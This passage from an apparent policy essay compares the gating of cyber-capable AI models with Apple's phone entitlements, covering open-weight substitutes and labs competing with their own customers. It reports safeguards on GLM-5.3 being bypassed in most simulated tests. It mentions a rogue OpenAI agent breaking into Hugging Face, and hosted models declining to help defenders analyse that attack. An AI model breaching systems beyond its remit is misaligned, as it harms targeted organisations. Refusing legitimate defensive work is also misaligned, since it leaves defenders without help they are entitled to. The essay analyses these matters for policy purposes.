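Apple grants access to a named function, such as Family Controls, that changes little from year to year, while the capabilities behind an access tier can grow a great deal with each new model. When Anthropic launched its three tiers in October, it said that they would include new models as they came out, and they now cover Mythos 5.2 as well as Mythos 5.1. A customer approved for the older model can therefore get the newer one without another review. OpenAI is more careful, at least with its specialised models, since it requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

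The limits of a model's access tier are also less clear than those of a phone entitlement. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports that even verified users can get a full answer to a request one day, a trimmed one on another and a refusal on a third. The article appears to draw on TechCrunch's July 2026 interviews with security researchers about refusals. Apple can test before release whether an app has an entitlement, but a laboratory can only estimate what a tier will allow.

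Phones and models also usually differ in who gets harmed. Uber's entitlement endangered people who had installed Uber, and they could delete the app once they heard about it. A hospital attacked with a model-written exploit has no relationship with the attacker or the laboratory. It can't withdraw consent, and it probably can't tell that a model was involved. Phone apps can also harm outsiders, since Facebook's research app may have captured messages from participants' friends, but with cyber tools, harm to outsiders is the main danger.

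This affects who can complain. Angry users helped expose problems on phones, but the victims of a misused model don't know which company to contact. OpenAI's participant terms require customers to cover claims that such victims bring against OpenAI, but a victim would first have to connect the attack to a particular account, and the best evidence of that is in OpenAI's and the customer's records.

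AI developers have one large advantage over Apple. An iPhone checks whether an app may use a function, but not why the app is using it. A hosted model receives every request in words or code, so its developer can monitor the work as it happens and stop it partway through. This monitoring reduces customers' privacy, and a developer that holds details of their unfixed security flaws becomes an attractive target itself.

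Revoking access also doesn't undo the help a customer has already received. When a laboratory closes an account, the exploits its model helped write keep working until someone repairs the flaws they use. The customer also keeps any attack tools and whatever they learned. Phone platforms have a version of this problem, since revoking Facebook's certificate didn't delete the data its app had collected. Unlike that data, though, a good attack tool can sometimes be used to break into a new company every week.

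After a serious case of misuse, the laboratory should therefore not only close the account but also find out what it was used to produce and warn the makers of the affected software. It can do this only if it has kept the requests and answers, which is a strong argument against zero data retention for the most dangerous tiers.

### Open-weight substitutes

A developer who can't get Apple's permission to use an iPhone function has no other way to offer it to iPhone owners, whereas someone refused access to a hosted model can download an open-weight one. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones.

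The gap between open and closed models in cyber ability is small and has been shrinking. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight model it had tested for cyber work, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. It later found that another open model, Kimi K3, was better than GLM-5.2 at developing exploits.

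The next version of Z.ai's model narrowed the gap in the area that had worried Anthropic most. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. They used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making a free rival look reckless. However, CAISI's separate assessment supports their claim about the model's ability. The exact bypass rate also matters less than it would for a hosted model, because anyone with the weights can retrain GLM-5.3 to refuse less.

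Z.ai restricted access only briefly. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it tested the model with vetted security partners for two weeks, then released the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. After that, Z.ai had no grant to withdraw. The model's size is still a practical barrier. It has 320 billion parameters, so even at half a byte each, the weights need about 160 gigabytes of memory, which is far more than an ordinary laptop has, though a criminal group can rent that much.

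Defenders are already using these substitutes. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face needed to analyse data from the attack, but leading American models declined to help. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that the company turned to GLM-5.2. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access afterwards. That access would have been more useful before the attack, and a company in the middle of an emergency is in a bad position to apply for it.

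The researchers interviewed that July gave further reasons for switching. InternetUA reports that Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, considers it almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. A model that refuses to help with the exploit therefore cannot help with part of the defensive job. Chris Thompson, who runs the company RemoteThreat, thinks the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models, which they can run without asking anyone's permission.

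Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, described a different motive. His colleagues use leading hosted models mostly to work out how compiled programs function, but they search for flaws and write exploits on local systems so that the results never leave the company. An unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Faster approval wouldn't bring this work back to a hosted model, because the company objects to sharing the findings at all.

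Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, argues in AsiaOne's report that restricting defenders while attackers have capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, wants all defenders to have powerful models without restrictions. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, concludes instead that American companies should keep their safeguards but allocate access more carefully.

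Olejnik is right about the abilities that open models already have. Refusing those to an honest defender achieves very little, because an attacker can get them elsewhere. Delangue's position goes too far for the newest models, where restrictions can still delay attackers by several months. That delay helps only if defenders get access early and repair what they find, and so far repairs have been much slower than discoveries. A tier should also become easier to enter as open models catch up with it. Otherwise the laboratory keeps vetting people for something they can download, and can't monitor those who give up on vetting and download it.

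### Laboratories that compete with their customers

Anthropic and OpenAI sell security products and also decide when other security companies may use their strongest models, much as Apple decides what rival watches may do.

The clearest evidence is Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, which was running on Mythos 5 by 21 August, before its partners' tools had the model. In early October, other vendors could register interest in offering a similar scanner as a "constrained product" but could not yet apply. So for at least six weeks, Anthropic sold a type of product that vendors outside its chosen partners had no ordinary way to get approved.

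Anthropic now accepts applications for constrained products at the Defense Access level, which removes part of the problem. For a good safety reason, it still doesn't accept products that let customers write their own prompts. A customer who wants to direct the model therefore has to buy that access from Anthropic or a platform it has approved, and a security vendor can't build a business on offering that access.

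The application process creates another worry. A vendor must tell Anthropic what its product does, who uses it and how customers interact with it. Anthropic needs this information to judge the risk, but it would also be useful to the people planning the next version of Claude Security. A simple safeguard would be to keep applications away from the product team and have an outsider confirm that the team can't see them.

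OpenAI has also treated some vendors differently from others. In June, its *Trusted Access for Cyber* help page barred members from using their access in products for customers. The same month, Axios reported that a new partner programme would let participating security vendors use their access this way. Starting with a few partners is a normal way to test something risky, but it also gave those vendors a lead over competitors that OpenAI hadn't picked.

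The Cursor case shows that this power can reach beyond security. Musk also founded xAI, a rival laboratory, and Cursor competes with OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. OpenAI says it is ending access because it can't be confident that SpaceX will follow its terms. According to The AI Downside, OpenAI cites a contract broken by Musk's company X and his admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Those are real grounds for distrust. But about a million paying Cursor customers stood to lose direct access to OpenAI's models inside the tool, and some of them would presumably move to Codex. An outsider can't tell how much of the decision came from distrust and how much from competition, and OpenAI may not be able to either.

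The laboratories have replied mostly with general aims. OpenAI has said that nobody should be picking winners and losers in cybersecurity, and Anthropic says it wants to reach defenders "as widely as we responsibly can". In August, both signed an open letter along with security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The letter asks AI companies to provide responsible access to models, funding and training (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). Anthropic also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. These commitments are worthwhile, but none specifies when a rival vendor will get a model or what it has to do to qualify.

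None of this evidence shows a laboratory refusing a competitor to protect its own product. The delays could have innocent causes, but a self-interested delay would look the same from outside.

The EU's approach to Apple suggests holding a gatekeeper's own product to the rules the gatekeeper sets for everyone else. Claude Security would go through the same review as a rival scanner, with the same limits on output and data retention, and a rival that met those conditions could use the model from the same day as Claude Security. If Anthropic thought the rival's version was more dangerous, it would have to explain why.
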